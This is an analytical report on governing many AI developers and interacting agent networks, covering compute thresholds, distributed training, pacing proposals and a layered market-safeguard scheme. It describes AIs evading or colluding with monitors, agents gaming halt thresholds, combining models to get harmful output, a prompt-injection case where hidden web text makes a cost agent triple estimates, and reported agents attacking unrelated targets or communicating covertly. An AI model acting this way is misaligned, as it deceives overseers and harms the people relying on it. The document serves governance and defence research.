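Having many developers may not protect people if none of their AIs can be trusted. The leading companies train similar models in similar ways, so a flaw in the method could affect all the models. The AIs might then compete or bargain with one another while people had little say, much as European empires checked one another's power for centuries with little benefit to the people they ruled.

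The usual answer is that the AIs would still hinder one another. Decker thinks a dangerous AI would behave like a cancer and have to evade the AIs monitoring it for long enough to cause a disaster. A monitor can be useful without sharing human values, as long as it gains more from reporting a plot than from joining it. A rival company also has a reason to publicise what its monitors find, whereas the managers of a single project could ignore an alarm that would delay their work.

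How well this works depends on how different the monitors are. Suppose three monitors each miss a fifth of all dangerous acts. If their mistakes are unrelated, fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous acts get past all three. If half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw that all three share, about 10 per cent do. The monitors might also agree not to report a plotter in return for a share of its gains.

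It also matters whether one bad AI is enough to cause a disaster. The table assumes that each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a bad AI.

| Developers | Chance of disaster if one bad AI is enough | Chance of disaster if every AI must be bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

The first column is closer to the case of an AI that helps someone release an engineered virus, since it may need no accomplices. The second is closer to the case of an AI trying to seize power, which has to overcome everyone who resists, including other AIs. If a single shared flaw caused all the failures, every figure in both columns would be 10 per cent, and the number of developers would make no difference. Extra developers therefore help most against an attempt to seize power, and only if their AIs fail in different ways.

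### National, international and private projects

The best-known proposal for a national project comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) called this a suicide race. The commission can't start such a programme itself, and the leading American developers are still separate companies. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also loose. No commercial industry was building atomic bombs in 1942, but a national AI project would have to take over companies that already have customers and investors, or compete with them for chips and staff.

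CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954, is a common model for an international AI project. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a strict version in 2023, a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, used the comparison more loosely in 2025 for a plan to fund large computing centres that many researchers and companies would share. CERN's founding treaty requires it to make its results public, which suits physics but would be dangerous for an AI project whose model weights could help someone build a weapon.

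In 2025 Forethought proposed a different model, Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. CERN gives each member state one vote, but Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their investment, and the American member began with about 61 per cent. A leading country would give up much less control by joining an AI project on Intelsat's terms, so it would be more likely to agree, but its partners would have less protection against it. Neither model has yet produced a leading AI developer.

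Regulated private competition is closest to what already exists, so it needs new laws more than a new organisation. Forethought suggests three rules for the leading company: outside oversight, cheap access for customers to models almost as good as its best, and a duty to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. At the growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a tenfold gap is a little under a year's progress, which is more than the present gap between the leading companies. If AI sped progress up tenfold, that gap would take only about a month to open. A limit set in effective compute would then restrain the leader when a limit set in months would not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a five-part outline for AI legislation in late November 2026.

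Other designs mix public and private development. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer could make its private competitors more careful, and the University of Chicago says Switzerland is pursuing something similar. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to pretraining models and testing their safety. The project would share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would end the race to train the largest model and still give customers a choice of suppliers. But every supplier would depend on the central project, which could keep its best model to itself or cut off a company that criticised it.

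## How many developers and interacting systems could be governed

Most existing rules for advanced AI are workable because few companies can build it. A regulator can identify the companies that train the largest models, test those models one at a time and track who buys the chips. All of this becomes harder if capability comes from combinations of smaller models with different owners.

### Computing thresholds

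The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold of 10^26 and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

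Compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. A high threshold also exempts universities and most start-ups, which can't afford training runs that large. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 calculations, few enough for a regulator to examine individually.

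But compute is only a rough guide to ability. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, was one of the best reasoning models of early 2025, yet it fell below the EU threshold. Better algorithms make such cases more common. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates, an ability that once took 10^25 calculations will take about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later.

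The Commission can designate a model like R1 as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of business users. A combination of models is harder to deal with. Suppose someone connects ten models that each took 5 × 10^24 calculations to train. Their combined total is five times the EU threshold, but neither law counts the models' training calculations together, and connecting them requires no further training. The AI Act's separate rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would still cover the combination, because those rules depend on what a system is for.

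### Testing models and controlling chips

Governments also test individual models. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Such tests work best for dangers that one model can pose by itself, such as breaking into a computer network.

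*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed how a combination of models can produce harmful output that tests of each model alone can miss. The researchers gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that doesn't. Together the two produced hacking scripts and manipulative posts much more often than either did alone. Testers could try combinations too, but 50 models make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, even before varying their tools and instructions.

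Chip controls are harder to escape, since a network of agents needs as many chips as a single system doing the same amount of computation, and very few companies make the chips. But a regulator who watched only for large purchases would miss a network that rented a little computing power from each of many data centres. Small models also run on ordinary hardware. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card.

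Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chips. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. That would help against smuggling, but it wouldn't show what the chips were running.

### Training spread over many sites

Rules based on compute would also weaken if people could train a leading model on computers scattered around the world. Normally this is too slow, because the chips have to exchange results after every training step. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, reduces the traffic:

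1. Each site receives a copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. It trains its copy for several hundred steps without contacting the other sites.
3. The sites send one another the changes in their weights and average them.
4. Every site updates its copy with the average and starts again.

The weights of a model with 10 billion parameters total about 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send at one gigabit per second. If a training step takes ten seconds, sites that exchange weights after every step spend 94 per cent of their time waiting, compared with 3 per cent for sites that exchange them after every 500 steps.

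In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method and computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The training took about 6 × 10^22 calculations. Covenant-72B, which its makers described in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 calculations, roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's.

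In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet were about a thousand times smaller than those of the leading companies, but were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years. Covenant-72B gives some reason to doubt that they will. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did some 16 months earlier, which is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than that of the leading companies. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but another reason for doubt is that a volunteer network has to attract chips that their owners could rent to an AI company instead.

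Large companies can spread training over several sites much more easily, because they can pay for fast connections between them. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. Epoch AI has sketched how a company could carry out a 10-gigawatt run at about two dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run would be harder to spot from a single building or power line, but it would still have one owner, whom a government could regulate. An open network would be harder to regulate, especially if no organisation had designed or directed it.

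### Proposals to slow down together

In autumn 2026 the heads of the leading companies began to propose limits on their own progress. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had changed his mind partly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and partly because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

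Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, to check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. Amodei warned that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

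Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both self-improvement and the pace of the frontier as a whole. The limit on self-improvement would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models.

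Amodei calls this waiting period a control rod for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A control rod in a nuclear reactor absorbs neutrons, which weakens each round of the reaction. A waiting period works more like the delayed neutrons in the Chicago pile, because it lengthens the time between generations of AI but leaves the gain from each one much the same.

On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each one. Altman and Brockman also value competition, partly because it helps prevent concentration of power. Common limits would let the companies remain separate.

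In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That seems too harsh, since a company without good safeguards would have to stop. But until the companies agree on numbers and on which safeguards are good enough, outsiders can't tell whether a limit would ever delay anyone.

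### A yardstick for the limits

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should measure progress towards a limit by comparing their models' perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that came next in a passage. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, so the model's perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although they give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

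Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure because it falls when a developer finds a better training algorithm as well as when the developer buys more chips. A commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to perplexity as the basis for a limit:

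- **It misses a lot.** Developers measure it after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve scientific problems or write code.
- **Companies could game it.** A developer might, for example, leave out training text that resembles the test, so that its model appears weaker than it is.
- **It would change how companies train.** They would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't cover.

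Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If this holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially once a cap has pushed companies towards other ways of improving their models, which is Kaplan's third objection.

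A cap on perplexity has the same gap as a computing threshold. It would apply to each base model separately, so a company could still connect many models just within the limit.

### What one company can do alone

Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that this is a very substantial delay when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better models.

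The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its forecasting model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks, and the company can use the results when it trains the delayed model.

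Waiting periods have a larger effect because they recur with every new model. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The two sets are not independent because they come from the same forecasting model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
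|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous stage. Even if all research into better models stopped during each wait, Anthropic would lose only 84 days. In practice, its researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the full 84 days is far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

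A mild measure barely slows the company that adopts it. Stopping this research altogether would slow the company much more, but its rivals are only a few months behind. If it stopped for a year and they didn't, it would probably lose the lead and have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. A measure this severe therefore needs the other companies to join.

An agreement among American companies would face the same problem with China. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, so he wants to pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they might slow down too, but nobody knows by how much.

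Lifland would also rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than block models that reach a certain capability without matching safeguards. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. Limiting compute also works best with a few companies and very large data centres.

### Risks that come from interaction

Even perfect control of every developer would leave some risks, because systems that are safe on their own can cause harm together. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million on Amazon. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the second set its price at 0.998 times the first's. Each rule was harmless if the rival's price did not change, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent every round.

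*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same outcome but fail to work together. Suppose one carmaker programs its cars to swerve left to avoid a head-on collision, and another programs its cars to swerve right. Each maker's cars avoid one another in every test, but a car from one maker will hit a car from the other.

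Conflict happens when agents have different goals and make one another worse off. Two companies' shopping agents might each flood a supplier with requests to get ahead of the other, until the supplier's website fails and neither can buy anything.

Collusion is cooperation that harms other people, and agents may be able to collude without communicating. Suppose two sellers' agents each earn $5 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $10 that day, but a price war then leaves both earning $1 a day. Over three days, an agent would earn $12 by undercutting and $15 if both kept the price high. An agent that learns by trial and error could discover this without being told to fix prices, and simulations cited by Tomašev and colleagues have shown that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high. In August 2026 METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated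 with one another during an evaluation.

### Four layers of protection

Tomašev and colleagues propose safeguards for a patchwork AGI that emerges from a network of agents. They assume that any one measure may fail, so they combine four layers.

| Layer | Main measures | How far anyone has tested them |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Agents trade in an enclosed market with controlled exits, registered owners, deposits and automatic halts | Stock exchanges use automatic halts, but the full design for AI agents is a proposal |
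| Safety of individual agents | Alignment training, off switches, containment and protection against malicious instructions | Developers use versions of all of these, with imperfect results |
| Monitoring | Tracking how agents interact, looking for clusters with unusual abilities, and independent human overseers | Companies monitor their own agents, but spotting general ability in a network is a proposal |
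| Regulation | Liability, safety standards, insurance and limits on concentration | All exist for companies, but not yet in a form designed for groups of agents |

They rely most on the market because people can observe and regulate messages between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a large model. An agent would need a verified owner before it could trade. If activity suddenly surged, the market would slow the agents involved or stop them all. American stock exchanges halted trading automatically on four days in March 2020, which gave people time to react. But an exchange handles a few standard kinds of transaction, while agents might be doing almost anything, so it would be harder for a program to distinguish a dangerous surge from ordinary heavy activity.

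Other rules would make harmful behaviour expensive. An agent that filled a shared database with material that was 95 per cent duplicate would pay a high fee, because duplicates make every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. An agent would also leave a deposit before it took on risky work, and lose it if caught cheating. Suppose it could gain $1,000 by cheating, and overseers catch one cheat in five. If it keeps the $1,000 even when caught, the deposit must be more than $5,000 for cheating to lose money on average. Small firms might be unable to afford such deposits, which would leave more of the market to large ones.

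The enclosed market has a more basic difficulty, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. Agents are useful because they affect the outside world, but any way they can affect it is also a way they can cause harm. People could approve the important actions, but a large network might produce far more requests than they could read. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so owners may prefer a market without them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let agents charge more, which would work only if customers valued the certificates.

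Protection for individual agents is the most developed layer, but it is far from reliable. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from a blockchain foundation, cites 2025 tests in which combined attacks on agents succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time on average. Newer models may resist such attacks better. CaMeL, a system built by researchers, limits where an agent may send information, so some attacks fail even if they fool the model.

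Monitoring has to account for agents that learn its rules. If the market halts any agent that makes more than 1,000 trades a minute, an agent that knows the limit can make 999 and keep trading. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose keeping the triggers for a halt secret and changing them, as financial auditors do with their checks.

### Tracing who is responsible

The legal layer depends on finding out which agent caused the harm and who owns it. In the earlier example of the storm-damaged roof, suppose the homeowner's agent claims $42,000, the insurer pays, and an inspector later finds that the repairs should have cost $14,000.

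1. The claim carries the digital signature of the homeowner's agent, and the market's register gives the company that runs it.
2. A tamper-resistant log shows that the figure came from the agent that estimates building costs, which belongs to a different company.
3. The cost agent's records show that it had just read a web page about timber prices. The page contained hidden text telling AI agents to triple their estimates.
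4. Investigators run the cost agent many times with the page and many times without it. It usually gives about $42,000 with the page and $14,000 without.
5. They check what each company had undertaken to do. The owner of the cost agent had switched off a compulsory filter for hidden instructions. The homeowner's agent should have questioned any estimate over twice the local average, and it didn't.

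A court might order the cost agent's owner to repay $21,000 of the $28,000 loss, starting with its deposit, and the other company to repay $7,000. Whoever wrote the hidden text would also be liable, if anyone could find them. Amodei similarly wants courts to divide responsibility according to fault, and argues that obeying AI laws shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

The split is a matter of judgement, because either safeguard would have prevented the loss. Some cases would be harder still, such as two pricing agents that learn to keep prices high, where the log may contain every step but no evidence that either owner did anything wrong. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm responsible for what its employees do together. But a group of agents that forms for one job and then breaks up has no money of its own, so the law would need to require deposits or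 insurance in advance.

Someone also has to run the register, the log and the emergency halt. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful company, or the network of agents itself, could take control of these and switch off the protections. Several independent operators would be harder to take over than one, but they would have to share enough of their records for investigators to trace a claim from one operator's market to another's.
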